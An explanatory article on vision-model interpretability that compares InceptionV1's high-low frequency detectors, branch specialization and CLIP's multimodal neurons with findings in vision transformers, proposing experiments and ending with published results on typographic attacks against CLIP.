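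The researchers acknowledged that the factors may have come out so cleanly partly because of a bottleneck between conv2d2 and mixed3a, where InceptionV1 reduces the channels to a small number. They multiplied the weights into and out of this bottleneck together. One conv2d2 neuron, number 181, already detects contrasts in texture and has some spatial structure of its own. If the detectors used that structure, its weights to 3a:70 should form a positive stripe down the middle, but they follow the pattern of the high-frequency group.

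### Use by boundary detectors

In the next layer, mixed3b, the detectors mainly feed neurons that respond to object boundaries. Schubert and colleagues ranked the mixed3b neurons by the overall strength of their weights from the high-low frequency detectors, and eight of the top 20 were boundary detectors of some kind. Others detect bumps, textures or line-like shapes.

Neuron 3b:345, for example, detects vertical boundaries. It has positive weights from high-low frequency detectors along a vertical line, largely regardless of which side has the finer texture. It also takes input from detectors of edges, colour contrasts and line endings, so a change in frequency is one of several cues that one object has ended and another has begun. Some neurons have negative weights from high-low frequency detectors where an object should continue without a break, so a change in texture there lowers their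 activation.

### Counterparts in other convolutional networks

Schubert and colleagues found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, and each network had a family covering all directions. The neurons were 29 to 33 percent of the way through each network's layers. An AlexNet trained on Places, a dataset of scene photographs, had at least three candidate neurons, for down-up, up-down and left-right transitions.

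This article compared weights across networks, which "Zoom In" had not done. The researchers repeated the factorization on AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and each time found one high-frequency and one low-frequency factor with nearly opposite spatial patterns. Some of these networks lack InceptionV1's bottleneck, so the bottleneck cannot fully explain this pattern. The evidence therefore extends to the circuit, although the weight comparison used InceptionV3 and the response comparison used InceptionV4. The description of what later layers do with the detectors covers only InceptionV1.

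All these networks are convolutional, which may also explain why the detectors appear at similar depths. A neuron near the input of a convolutional network covers too small an area of the image to compare two textures, and this area grows with each layer. A ViT's attention heads can compare distant patches from the first block on, so there is no strong reason to expect the detectors to appear a third of the way through.

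### Similar cells in the mouse

The most detailed evidence from outside convolutional networks comes from animals. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded thousands of neurons in the first cortical area that processes vision while awake mice looked at 5,100 natural images. They trained artificial networks to predict each neuron's responses, then used these networks to design 20 images per neuron that differed as much as possible but were all predicted to activate it strongly. When they showed such images to the same mice, the average response was about 75 percent of the response to the neuron's best image, compared with a predicted 85 percent.

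Many neurons had a two-part receptive field (the area of the image that affects a neuron). One part responded to almost any section of a particular texture, while the other required a fixed pattern. In 76.5 percent of the 1,200 randomly chosen neurons analyzed, the texture part was tuned to higher frequencies than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues note the close parallel with high-low frequency detectors.

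They also took photographs of birds, kept their outlines, and filled the bird and the background with different stripes. For 39.2 percent of the neurons, the best image contained a boundary where only the frequency changed. For 38.3 percent, both frequency and orientation changed, and for 21.6 percent, only orientation changed.

The striped birds are weaker evidence than the recordings because the researchers showed them to the predictive networks and not to the mice. Those networks are also convolutional, so their design could have influenced the result. For the first finding, Ding and colleagues reduced this worry by designing images with a different type of model, which gave similar results. The two sides of InceptionV1's detectors have nearly mirror-image weights, whereas a mouse neuron tolerates shifts in the fine texture but not in the coarse pattern. Even so, a similar response in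 a mouse makes it less likely that the feature is a quirk of a few image classifiers.

### Depth and boundary concepts in DINOv2

Nobody seems to have published a direct test for high-low frequency detectors in any ViT, including supervised ViTs, CLIP and DINOv2, so whether ViTs have them is still an open question.

The closest thing to a test is *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang et al., 2026), a study of DINOv2. It trained an SAE with 32,000 features, called concepts, on the model's output tokens for ImageNet images, with at most eight concepts active per token. It also required each concept's direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which makes the results more consistent across training runs. The SAE explained more than 88 percent of the variance.

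They then looked at which concepts matter for estimating depth, the distance from the camera to each part of a scene. A simple linear layer reads depth from DINOv2's tokens. To rank the concepts, the researchers multiplied each concept's average activation by its weight in this layer. They altered images in five ways and measured how the activations of the most important concepts changed:

- local median blurring, to suppress shadows
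- blurring of the whole image, to remove fine detail
- filtering that leaves only high frequencies
- enhancement of soft edges
- geometric warping, to distort perspective

The concepts fell into three groups. One was sensitive mainly to perspective cues, another to shadows, and the third to blurring and median filtering. Fel and colleagues describe the third group as responding to "local frequency transitions" and cite the article on high-low frequency detectors for comparison. So a ViT appears to contain features related to changes in texture, and DINOv2 learned them without labels or depth information.

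However, blurring an image is a poor test for a transition because it removes fine texture everywhere, so it would also affect a concept that detects fur or gravel. The example images partly support the description because they show areas where texture changes. But the study doesn't report whether each concept responds more strongly to one direction, whether it matters which side has the finer texture, or how earlier layers produce the concept. Fel and colleagues also found that many concepts mix several cues.

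They compare these concepts to the "bokeh" (out-of-focus background blur) features in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024). Those features come from a convolutional network, ResNet50, and the study describes them as low-frequency detectors. A blur detector is closer to the low-frequency half of the InceptionV1 circuit than to the high-low frequency detector itself.

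DINOv2 also has features that resemble the InceptionV1 neurons that receive input from high-low frequency detectors. Fel and colleagues found that the 50 most important concepts for segmentation, the task of assigning each part of an image to an object, all followed outlines and other boundaries. This finding doesn't show whether the concepts depend on changes in texture, as 3b:345 does, or only on edges and colour.

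### What a general preference for low frequencies shows

Several studies have found that ViTs favour low frequencies. In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components*, Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2022) compared ViT-Base with two ResNets that they trained with the same data augmentation. ViT-Base was the most accurate on normal ImageNet images, at 82.0 percent, against 79.8 percent for ResNet-50 and 81.6 percent for ResNet-101. It was also more accurate than the ResNets on images with the high frequencies removed, but less accurate on images with the low frequencies removed.

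Two later studies report similar results. *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models* (2024) found that transformers seem more biased toward low-frequency features than convolutional networks are. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) suggests that DINOv3 relies on broad, low-frequency structure when used to help identify AI-generated images.

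Attention may explain this. *Frequency-Dynamic Attention Modulation for Dense Prediction* (Chen, Gu and Fu, 2025) treats each row of an attention matrix as a filter over the grid of tokens. The weights in a row are positive and sum to one, so the output is a weighted average. Averaging preserves a uniform pattern and weakens any pattern that varies across the grid. If one layer keeps 80 percent of a pattern, 12 such layers keep 0.8¹² ≈ 7 percent.

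This calculation applies to a stack of attention layers alone, and Chen and colleagues demonstrated the rapid loss on such a stack. A real ViT adds each layer's input back to its output. If we simplify by assuming that the attention layers only average, each layer multiplies the uniform pattern by 1 + 1 = 2 and the varying one by 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. After 12 layers, the varying pattern still has 0.9¹² = 28 percent of its original strength relative to the uniform one. The MLP layers can also strengthen the varying pattern. Still, the loss seems to matter in practice. When Chen and colleagues changed a small ViT to preserve more high frequencies, its score on a standard segmentation test rose from 35.7 to 38.3.

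The preference also isn't fixed by the architecture. Bai and colleagues trained a ViT to imitate the predictions of a convolutional network, and its accuracy rose to 83.6 percent, mainly because it made better use of high frequencies. The choice of data augmentation also had an effect. The results may also depend on how researchers measure the preference. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (2025) tested models with striped patterns of different frequencies and contrasts, and many were less sensitive at low frequencies. The researchers suggest that this may make the models less dependent on lighting.

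None of these measurements can show whether a ViT has high-low frequency detectors. They summarise a whole model or layer, but only fifteen neurons in InceptionV1 were such detectors. Fifteen detectors among the 36,864 neurons of ViT-Base would hardly change an average. A detector also needs information about both high and low frequencies. A model that favours low frequencies overall could still keep enough fine detail to tell fur from a blurred lawn, and a model that is very sensitive to high frequencies might have only texture features, with nothing that compares the two sides of a boundary. *Beyond Compression* (2026) has the same problem, although it examines how access to frequency information changes from layer to layer.

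The argument about attention also applies only to frequencies across the grid of tokens, not across pixels. With 16-pixel patches, the fastest alternation between tokens repeats every 32 pixels. Fur that repeats every 4 pixels varies within each patch, so the model has to represent it in the values of each token's vector. Neighbouring tokens in an area of fur therefore have similar values for fine texture. This is a low-frequency pattern on the grid, so averaging changes it little.

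A row of six tokens crossing the edge of the fur might have the values 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Averaging each token with its immediate neighbours gives 1, 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0, 0. The boundary is softer, but a later layer could still detect it.

### A direct test for ViTs

The stimuli that Schubert and colleagues used on InceptionV1 would also work on a ViT, with some changes to suit the patch grid. The basic image would be 224 pixels wide, with fine texture on one side of a straight boundary and coarse texture on the other. In a ViT with 16-pixel patches, a vertical boundary at pixel 112 falls between the seventh and eighth columns of patches. Each patch then contains only one texture, so the model can detect the change only by comparing tokens through attention. If the boundary moves 8 pixels to the right, it runs through the middle of the eighth column. Each patch in that column then contains both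 textures, so a single token has enough information to detect the change.

DINOv2 has 14-pixel patches, so pixel 112 is again on a patch edge (8 × 14 = 112), but the shift to the middle of a patch is 7 pixels.

The two textures should each repeat a whole number of times in half a patch and have the same contrast and average brightness, so that the boundary does not create a step in brightness at either position. For 16-pixel patches, patterns that repeat every 4 and every 8 pixels meet the first condition. For DINOv2, repeats of 3.5 and 7 pixels would meet it. Both pairs have a frequency ratio of 2. Other pairs would give different ratios, and a ratio of 1, with the same texture on both sides, would serve as a control.

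The boundary should then rotate through 360 degrees while the textures stay at a fixed orientation. Otherwise a neuron that prefers stripes at a certain angle could look like a boundary detector. Comparing a boundary at a patch edge with one in the middle of a patch works only for horizontal and vertical boundaries, because a tilted line cuts through different patches at different points. Further controls would include uniform fine texture, uniform coarse texture, and a plain step in brightness.

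Researchers would have to record the activations of neurons and SAE features in every layer and at every token, not just those at the boundary. Fel and colleagues found "Elsewhere" concepts in DINOv2 that depend on an object but are active only in tokens outside it. A feature for a change in texture could likewise be active away from the change.

| Result | Likely interpretation |
| --- | --- |
| Features respond at both positions, weakly to the controls, and together cover all directions | The responses and the family in InceptionV1 recur in the ViT |
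| Features respond only when the boundary is inside a patch | The ViT detects changes within a token but does not compare neighbouring tokens |
| Features respond only when the boundary is on a patch edge | The ViT compares tokens, and patches with both textures disrupt the comparison |
| Features respond equally to uniform fine texture | They detect texture, not a transition |
| SAE features respond but single neurons do not | The ViT represents the transition as a direction across many neurons |
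| Neither responds | The ViT probably lacks the feature at these frequencies, unless the SAE missed it |

A feature that responds only inside patches could still be useful, because if vertical boundaries fall at random, only one in 16 lies exactly on a patch edge. But its response would depend on where the boundary happens to fall, which has little effect on InceptionV1.

If researchers find suitable features, they could then compare the circuits. Blocking attention between tokens should remove the response to a boundary on a patch edge, since no token there contains both textures. If the response to a boundary inside a patch remains, the patch embedding and MLP layers are enough to produce it. To test whether the transformer uses InceptionV1's algorithm, researchers could look for features in earlier layers that respond to fine texture regardless of direction. If it does, removing these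 features from tokens on the fine side should weaken the response, and so should adding them to tokens on the coarse side, where InceptionV1's detectors have negative weights. Detectors for different directions should also use the same texture features.

The bird outlines that Ding and colleagues filled with stripes would be a good way to test whether the boundary concepts in DINOv2 use high-low frequency features. Only frequency marks these outlines, so the concepts could not rely on colour or brightness. If they still followed the bird's outline, researchers could remove the candidate high-low frequency features and see whether the concepts stop following it.

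## Branch specialization and attention heads

Branch specialization concerns where features, such as curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, are located in a network. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) defines a branch as a sequence of layers that temporarily has no access to what the network computes in parallel. Each of InceptionV1's nine modules has four branches. A given feature is equally likely to appear in any neuron of an ordinary layer, but in a branched layer, features of one kind often appear in the same branch.

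### The cases in AlexNet and InceptionV1

The oldest case is AlexNet (2012). Its designers split the first two layers in half to train the network on two graphics processors, and the halves exchange no information until after the second layer. One half developed black-and-white filters for edges and stripes, and the other detectors for broad areas of colour. This specialization is so faint in the later layers that Voss and colleagues could not rule out noise.

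They found much clearer cases in InceptionV1, mostly in the 5 by 5 branches, which are small compared with their layers:

| Branch | Share of the layer's neurons | Kind of feature | Found in the branch | Odds by chance, according to the article |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mixed3a, 5 by 5 | 32 of 256 | Black and white versus colour | 9 of 9 | Less than 1 in 10⁸ |
| mixed3b, 5 by 5 | 96 of 480 | Curves, circles, spirals and similar shapes | 30 of 30 | Less than 1 in 10²⁰ |

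The 5×5 branch of mixed4a seems to specialize in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry, but nobody had sorted all of that layer's neurons into categories, so there is no count of how many fit this pattern.

### What the odds assume

The ten curve detectors from the earlier Circuits work are among the thirty. If each had landed in a random neuron of mixed3b, independently of the others, the chance of finding all ten in the 5 by 5 branch would be

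(96/480)¹⁰ = 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 9.8 million

Two detectors can't occupy the same neuron, so the exact probability is 96/480 × 95/479 × … × 87/471, or about 1 in 14 million.

Both figures assume that someone chose the 5 by 5 branch in advance. Ten curve detectors in the 3 by 3 branch, which has 192 neurons, would have looked just as striking. The chance that all ten land in the same branch, whichever of the four it is, is about 1 in 9,400.

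The calculation also assumes that every neuron could have become a curve detector. The other two branches end in 1 by 1 filters, which can't compare neighbouring positions, so they are poorly suited to detecting curves. If curve detectors could form only in the 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 branches, and clustering in either would have counted, the chance rises to (1/3)¹⁰ + (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 58. For all thirty curve-related features it is still about 1 in 190,000, so the larger count is much better evidence.

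The weakest assumption is that each curve detector lands in a branch independently of the others. The detectors are roughly rotated copies of one another and draw on the same earlier features, so training may well place them as a group, and a whole group would land in the 5 by 5 branch one time in five. Voss and colleagues claim that the detectors do group together, and the small probabilities support that claim over random scatter. The probabilities don't show why the group formed or why it formed in that branch.

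Voss and colleagues argue that filter size alone doesn't explain the specialization, though it is an obvious candidate because the 5 by 5 branch has the largest filters. Mixed3a and mixed3b are neighbouring layers with fairly similar features at the same scale. If filter size alone determined what each branch detects, mixed3a's 5 by 5 branch should contain curves and mixed3b's should contain colour detectors, and neither does. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on two layers of one network.

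### Why the same groups form again

Voss and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which training favors features in the first half of a branch that the second half can use, and the second half tends to form features from whatever the first half provides. In mixed3b, the 5 by 5 filters receive only 32 channels. Once some of those channels represent parts of curves, another curve detector is easy to add.

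The loop explains why a branch specializes, but not why it specializes in the same thing each time. AlexNet's split between colour and greyscale returns when researchers retrain the network. It also appears in other architectures whose first few layers are split in two, including some trained on Places instead of ImageNet. The article does not report how many runs this is based on, and it describes its claim that curve branches are common in other networks as anecdotal.

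To test whether the groups exist even without branches, the researchers took the absolute values of the weights between the first two layers of an InceptionV1, which have no branches. They then applied singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in a table of numbers. The main pattern separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones, meaning each group connects mostly to its own kind in the next layer. The second pattern seemed to correspond to frequency. A version trained on Places365 gave similar results.

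This suggested that a network with more than two branches would also split by frequency. They then built a small ImageNet model with four branches in its first layer. One branch specialized in high-frequency black-and-white patterns, one in mostly black-and-white patterns of middle frequency, one in middle-frequency colour and one in low-frequency colour. This result comes from one model, but they had predicted the split by frequency beforehand.

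*Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) calls such observations qualitative and gives a more systematic account of the role of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training.

The thirty out of thirty result is about neurons, and later work with SAEs suggests that features, treated as directions, specialize to varying degrees. In an appendix to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained an SAE on all four branches of mixed3b together. Curve features were among the most concentrated, but even the most specialized feature had only about 80 percent of its positive weight on the 5 by 5 branch, and many other features seemed to be spread across branches. Bozoukov reports further examples of specialization in mixed4a to mixed4e, in the 5 by 5 branches and in one 1 by 1 branch.

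### Candidates for a branch in a ViT

A standard ViT has no branches like these, so nobody can check whether its curve features collect in one. Researchers have to choose a substitute:

| Part of the ViT | Similarity to an Inception branch | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention heads | They run in parallel and exchange nothing within a layer | They all read from and add to one residual stream, and MLP neurons belong to no head |
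| Experts in a mixture-of-experts ViT | Each has its own MLP neurons | Each token goes to only a few of them |
| Whole blocks | Their outputs add up, as if they ran side by side | Later blocks read what earlier ones wrote |

InceptionV1 stacks its branches' outputs as separate channels, so a neuron's channel identifies the branch it belongs to. In ViT-Base, all 12 heads in a layer can contribute to any of the 768 numbers in a token's residual stream, so a curve feature there can't be assigned to a head by its position. Researchers can only examine where each head attends and what it adds to the stream.

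A mixture-of-experts ViT replaces some of its MLP layers with several separate MLPs, called experts, and a learned router that picks one or a few of them for each token. Every MLP neuron in such a layer belongs to exactly one expert, so researchers could repeat the count from mixed3b. But the result would mean something different, because all four Inception branches process every position, while each expert processes only the tokens routed to it. If the router sent most tokens with curves to one expert, curve neurons would form there because the other experts rarely received tokens with curves.

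A whole block is the broadest candidate for a branch in a vision transformer (ViT). Voss and colleagues count the blocks of a residual network as branches, and say that in very deep residual networks, such as ResNet-152, the blocks typically specialize. A ViT has the same additive structure, in which each block adds its output to its input, and the most detailed study of ViT heads depends on this structure.

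### Heads with roles in CLIP

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, studied ViT versions of CLIP. Leaving out normalization, the model's description of an image is a sum:

P·z₀ + Σ P·Attention_l + Σ P·MLP_l

Here z₀ is the initial class token, the sums run over all layers l, and P is the matrix that maps the result into CLIP's shared space for images and captions. Each attention term is a sum over heads, so each head contributes a vector that researchers can compare directly with text.

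They first checked which terms matter by replacing them with their average over many images. Replacing all the MLP terms reduced the accuracy of CLIP ViT-L on ImageNet from 75.25 to 74.12 percent. Replacing the attention terms before the last four layers made little difference either. Those layers still matter indirectly, because later heads read their output. The researchers then concentrated on the 64 heads in the last four layers, and labelled each with an algorithm called TextSpan:

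1. Record the head's output vector for many images.
2. From a pool of 3,498 short descriptions, choose the one along whose direction the outputs vary most.
3. Remove that direction from the outputs and from the remaining descriptions.
4. Repeat, up to 60 times.

Suppose a head outputs (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) for four images, and the directions for "red" and "two dogs" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The variance is (9 + 9)/4 = 4.5 along "red" and (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 along "two dogs". TextSpan chooses "red" first because it explains 90 percent of the variance, so the head would look like a colour head.

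The descriptions for some heads shared a clear theme. For one head in layer 22, the first descriptions were a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval. Other heads had lists of letters, animals, places or numbers of people. When the researchers kept only the part of each head's output that its 60 descriptions could express, and averaged out everything else, accuracy was still 72.77 percent.

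The lists probably make the heads look a little more specialized than they are. After seeing early results, the researchers asked ChatGPT for more descriptions of the patterns they had found, such as colours, and having more colour phrases in the pool makes it easier for a colour head's list to contain only colours. Many heads have lists with no such theme. The list for one head in layer 20 starts with a bowl, a bottle, "nostalgic pathways" and a laptop. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that some heads may have no coherent role, that the pool may lack the right descriptions, or that some heads can only be understood together.

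Removing heads provides more convincing evidence. The Waterbirds dataset pastes photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, and models often mistake a waterbird on land for a landbird. The researchers replaced the outputs of the heads they had labelled as location heads with their averages, then measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. For comparison, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials and kept the best result.

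| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads (best of five tries) | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

The labels evidently capture something the model uses, though the effect is far larger in ViT-L than in the other two.

These roles are less exclusive than those of Inception's branches. One branch of mixed3b contains every curve-related neuron, whereas in CLIP ViT-L at least four heads have lists made up largely of colours, and many more have lists of places. The roles also appear in late layers and concern properties of a whole picture that a caption might mention, while the Inception branches sort edges, colours and curves in early layers. Training on captions may be responsible for some of the heads' roles. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in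 ViTs Beyond CLIP* extends the approach to other ViTs by learning a linear map from their components into CLIP's space, so the labels for those models depend partly on the map.

### Local and global heads

A head's range of attention is easier to measure than what it attends to. Researchers average the distance from each token to every other token, weighted by attention, and then average over tokens and images. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues did this with 5,000 images in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021). Like Dosovitskiy and colleagues, they found both local and global heads in the lowest layers of ViTs trained on 300 million images. Every head in the highest layers was global.

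They also compared groups of heads from the first block with early layers of a ResNet, using a measure of how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same images. Similarity was highest for the most local heads and fell steadily as the heads' range grew. The local heads do roughly what early convolutions do, while other heads in the same block do something else. This is the closest thing to a convolutional branch that anyone has found in a ViT.

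The mix of local and global heads depends on the training data and objective. When Raghu and colleagues trained their two largest models on ImageNet alone, local heads did not form in the early layers. *Teaching Matters* (2022) compared ViTs trained in six ways and found only global heads in the last layers of four of them, including the supervised model and CLIP. The other two, MAE and BEiT, were trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, and their last layers still had heads with a mixture of attention ranges.

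Data augmentation can determine whether a ViT develops local attention heads. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, trained a small ViT with 64 heads on CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 tiny training images, with every combination of three techniques. One was CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels to match. They measured each head's attention distance on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the diagonal of the image. The most local head scored 0.024 or less in all four conditions with CutMix, while no head scored below 0.210 without it.

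The head with the lowest score, 0.008, is almost too local to be interesting. On the 8 by 8 grid, the nearest patch is about 0.10 away, so a score of 0.008 means that at least 92 percent of the attention between patches stays on the patch it came from. The head therefore behaves more like a 1 by 1 filter than a 5 by 5 one. The effect was also much weaker on two other datasets (a fall from 0.317 to 0.199 on CIFAR-10, for instance), and the researchers trained each model only once.

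### Whether roles recur across runs and models

The broadest comparison across models concerns heads that favour either objects or backgrounds. In *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) added up the attention each token receives in a head, then calculated how often a random object token receives more than a random background token. If two object tokens receive 5 and 2, and two background tokens receive 3 and 1, the object token receives more in three of the four pairings, which gives a score of 0.75. A score of 0.25 shows an equally strong preference for backgrounds, so it also counts as 0.75. Their index averages these scores over images, layers and heads, and 0.5 means no preference.

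Two 32-layer ViTs trained under the same conditions scored 0.606 with full attention in every layer and 0.577 with attention confined to separate windows in 28 layers. Among 16 published image encoders, the 11 with full attention averaged about 0.631 and the five with windows averaged 0.585, and every full-attention encoder scored higher than every windowed one. Replacing the separate windows with overlapping ones that slide along the token sequence raised the windowed ViT's score to 0.588, and a better ordering of the patches raised it to 0.600.

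So a preference for objects or backgrounds occurs in many ViTs, and the architecture affects its strength. The average preference is weak, though, because 0.606 is close to an even split of 0.5. The index also can't show whether heads in two models have the same roles, or whether a head is consistent across images, because a head with 0.7 on one image and 0.3 on the next scores 0.7 on both. He and colleagues do report that heads in their full-attention model keep the same preference from image to image, but they base this on looking at maps of individual heads.

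Nobody seems to have trained an image ViT several times and checked whether the same head roles reappear, as Voss and colleagues did with AlexNet's branches. The closest evidence comes from video generation models. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) found that strongly specialized heads consistently appeared in the first temporal block across training runs, but their positions within the block matched only at chance level.

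There is no reason to expect head 3 to have the same role in every training run, because the heads in a layer have identical designs and swapping two of them along with their weights doesn't change the output. AlexNet's two halves are also interchangeable. Inception's branches have different filter sizes, so "the 5 by 5 branch" means the same thing in every run. A fair test in ViTs would compare the set of roles in each run and ignore the head numbering.

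A role could also be missing from some runs because models have more heads than they need. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which heads start out alike and then align, one after another, with different signals in the data. The model was developed to explain the observation that some heads specialize in stages while many others remain redundant.

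There is even less evidence that these heads recur across models. Gandelsman and colleagues found location heads to remove in all three sizes of CLIP, which is some evidence of recurrence, but all three models learned from the same captioned images.

### Specialization by design

Some ViTs have specialized heads by design. *Fast Vision Transformers with HiLo Attention* (Pan, Cai and Zhuang, 2022) introduces HiLo attention, developed mainly for speed, which divides the heads in each attention layer into two groups. The first group attends only within small windows, such as 2 by 2 tokens, and is meant for high frequencies. For the second group, the layer averages each window into a single token before computing keys and values, so every position can attend to a coarse version of the whole image, which suits low frequencies.

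These heads are not evidence that ViTs develop local and global heads, because the design prevents the first group from attending globally. The design also doesn't guarantee that each group handles only the frequencies it is named for. Averaging removes fine variation from the second group's input, but nothing removes low frequencies from the first group's. A head in the first group that spreads its attention evenly over a 2 by 2 window acts as a blurring filter.

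The Inception Transformer, also from 2022, goes further by bringing back actual branches. Here too, the designers chose the division of labour. They split a layer's channels among max-pooling, convolution and attention, intended the first two for high frequencies, and gave attention a larger share of the channels in deeper layers.

In an intermediate case, the training objective rewards heads for dividing up the image but doesn't assign a region to any particular head. Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, found that heads in the last layer of an ordinary DINOv2 model mostly attend to the centre of the image on average, although they differ in the content they pick out. They added two terms to the training objective. One selects the heads that attend most to a random box and trains their combined output to match the model's output for that box alone. The other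 does the same for the area outside the box. With both terms, different heads came to cover different regions. The score for separating objects from backgrounds rose from 63.7 to 67.3 percent, while one measure of classification accuracy fell from 81.7 to 80.3 percent.

Branch specialization in InceptionV1 is partly designed and partly learned. Szegedy and colleagues chose the filter sizes and kept the branches separate, but one branch came to specialize in curves during training. The comparable question for HiLo is whether one group of heads comes to specialize in something nobody planned, such as colour.

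Two experiments on convolutional networks would carry over to ViTs fairly directly. For a network without branches, researchers could multiply the output weights of every neuron in one MLP layer by the input weights of every neuron in the next. In ViT-Base, this gives a 3,072 by 3,072 table of connections, which are approximate because the calculation leaves out the attention layer and normalization in between. If singular value decomposition of the absolute values again separated colour from black and white in the first layers, the grouping would not depend on convolution between those layers. Researchers could also split the first two blocks of a ViT into two streams of 384 numbers, each with its own patch embedding, six heads and MLP neurons, and join the streams afterwards. Several training runs would show whether one stream regularly specializes in colour and the other in edges, as in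 AlexNet.

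## Multimodal neurons in CLIP

The multimodal neurons that Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* come from CLIP's image encoder rather than from InceptionV1. They use the term for neurons that respond to the same subject in a photograph, in a drawing and as a written name. They mainly studied RN50x4, a version of the encoder that is a ResNet-50 scaled up fourfold.

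All three stimuli are images. The image encoder never receives a caption, so one of its neurons can respond to the word "spider" only if those letters appear in the picture. CLIP learned to read as a by-product of learning to match images with captions, presumably because the signs, labels and slogans in a picture often help predict its caption.

CLIP's ViT and ResNet encoders were trained on the same captioned images with the same objective, so comparing them should show what the architecture contributes. That is much harder to determine by comparing InceptionV1 with a ViT trained on different images.

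### Photographs, drawings and written names

The idea for the test came from neuroscience. A 2005 letter in Nature described neurons in the human brain that responded to one particular person, such as the actress Halle Berry, in photographs, in drawings and as a written name. Goh and colleagues found a similar neuron, number 244 in the last convolutional layer of RN50x4, and compared it with a person detector in InceptionV1:

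| Type of image | CLIP RN50x4, neuron 244 | InceptionV1, neuron 483 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | Spider-Man in costume, spiders | Faces of people |
| Drawings | Spider-Man comics, spider icons | No significant response to drawn faces |
| Written words | "spider" and some others | No significant response |

The comparison is uneven because one neuron detects a character and the other detects people in general. ImageNet has several categories of spider, so a spider detector from InceptionV1 would have been a fairer choice. Still, InceptionV1 learned only from pictures with category labels, which did little to encourage a connection between spiders and the written word "spider".

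For each neuron, the researchers examined images optimized to activate it, the dataset images that activated it most, and the English words that activated it most when printed as pictures. They sorted a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer by hand. Of these, 38 were interpretable, nine were polysemantic but had interpretable parts, and three remained unclear. But an interpretable neuron need not be multimodal, and the researchers did not report how many neurons respond to all three types of image.

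A "yellow" neuron in CLIP responds to the colour and to the printed words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". Emotion neurons respond to facial expressions, body language and words. Region neurons respond to place names, architecture and clothing, and many also respond to the matching part of an unlabelled world map. For 64 neurons, or 2.5 percent of the layer, the five most activating words were all geographic.

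The most careful checks resemble the work on curve detectors. The researchers labelled about 650 images that activated a Donald Trump neuron to different degrees. More than 90 percent of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, while his associates Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated the neuron more weakly. For an East Africa neuron, they labelled more than 400 images without seeing the activations. Flags and country names activated it most strongly. Medium activations were far more common, came mostly from pictures of people, and seemed to depend on the people's ethnicity. The most strongly activating images alone would not have shown this, and most work on CLIP's ViT encoders relies on such images.

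Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in all four CLIP models they examined, which differed in size. Individual neurons recurred less reliably. Every model had a neuron for Trump and one for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom, which seemed to be covered by a Europe neuron instead.

Many subjects have no neuron of their own in CLIP, which represents most of the people it recognizes with a combination of neurons. OpenAI's summary of the work gives San Francisco as another example. CLIP can often identify photographs taken there, and sometimes the neighbourhood, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected that a direction or some more complicated structure represents the city. A search through single neurons can therefore miss multimodal features even in CLIP, where researchers first found them.

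Goh and colleagues attributed the neurons to CLIP's training objective. Language models tend to learn abstract topics, such as a region or a holiday. An image encoder trained to match the output of a text encoder that represents such topics has to develop visual versions of them. The researchers also examined an early version of CLIP trained to predict captions word by word instead of matching them with images, and its features seemed quite similar. This suggests that learning from captions matters more than how the captions are used.

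### Words that change a classification

Because these neurons respond to text, text in a picture can make CLIP misclassify the object shown. OpenAI describes a finance neuron, number 1330, that responds to both piggy banks and rows of dollar signs. Printing dollar signs over a photograph of a dog can make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. OpenAI calls this a typographic attack.

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" measured how printed text affects classification by adding the same text at eight fixed places in each of 1,000 ImageNet images. A linear classifier trained on top of CLIP's image encoder then labeled the images. An attack succeeded if it changed the classifier's top choice to the intended category.

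| Printed text | Intended category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| trash | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The researchers picked these words because they worked, so a randomly chosen word would probably do worse. But they found three of the four by looking for neurons sensitive to particular text. "Meow" contains no part of "Siamese cat", so the attack depends on the word's meaning or associations, not just its spelling.

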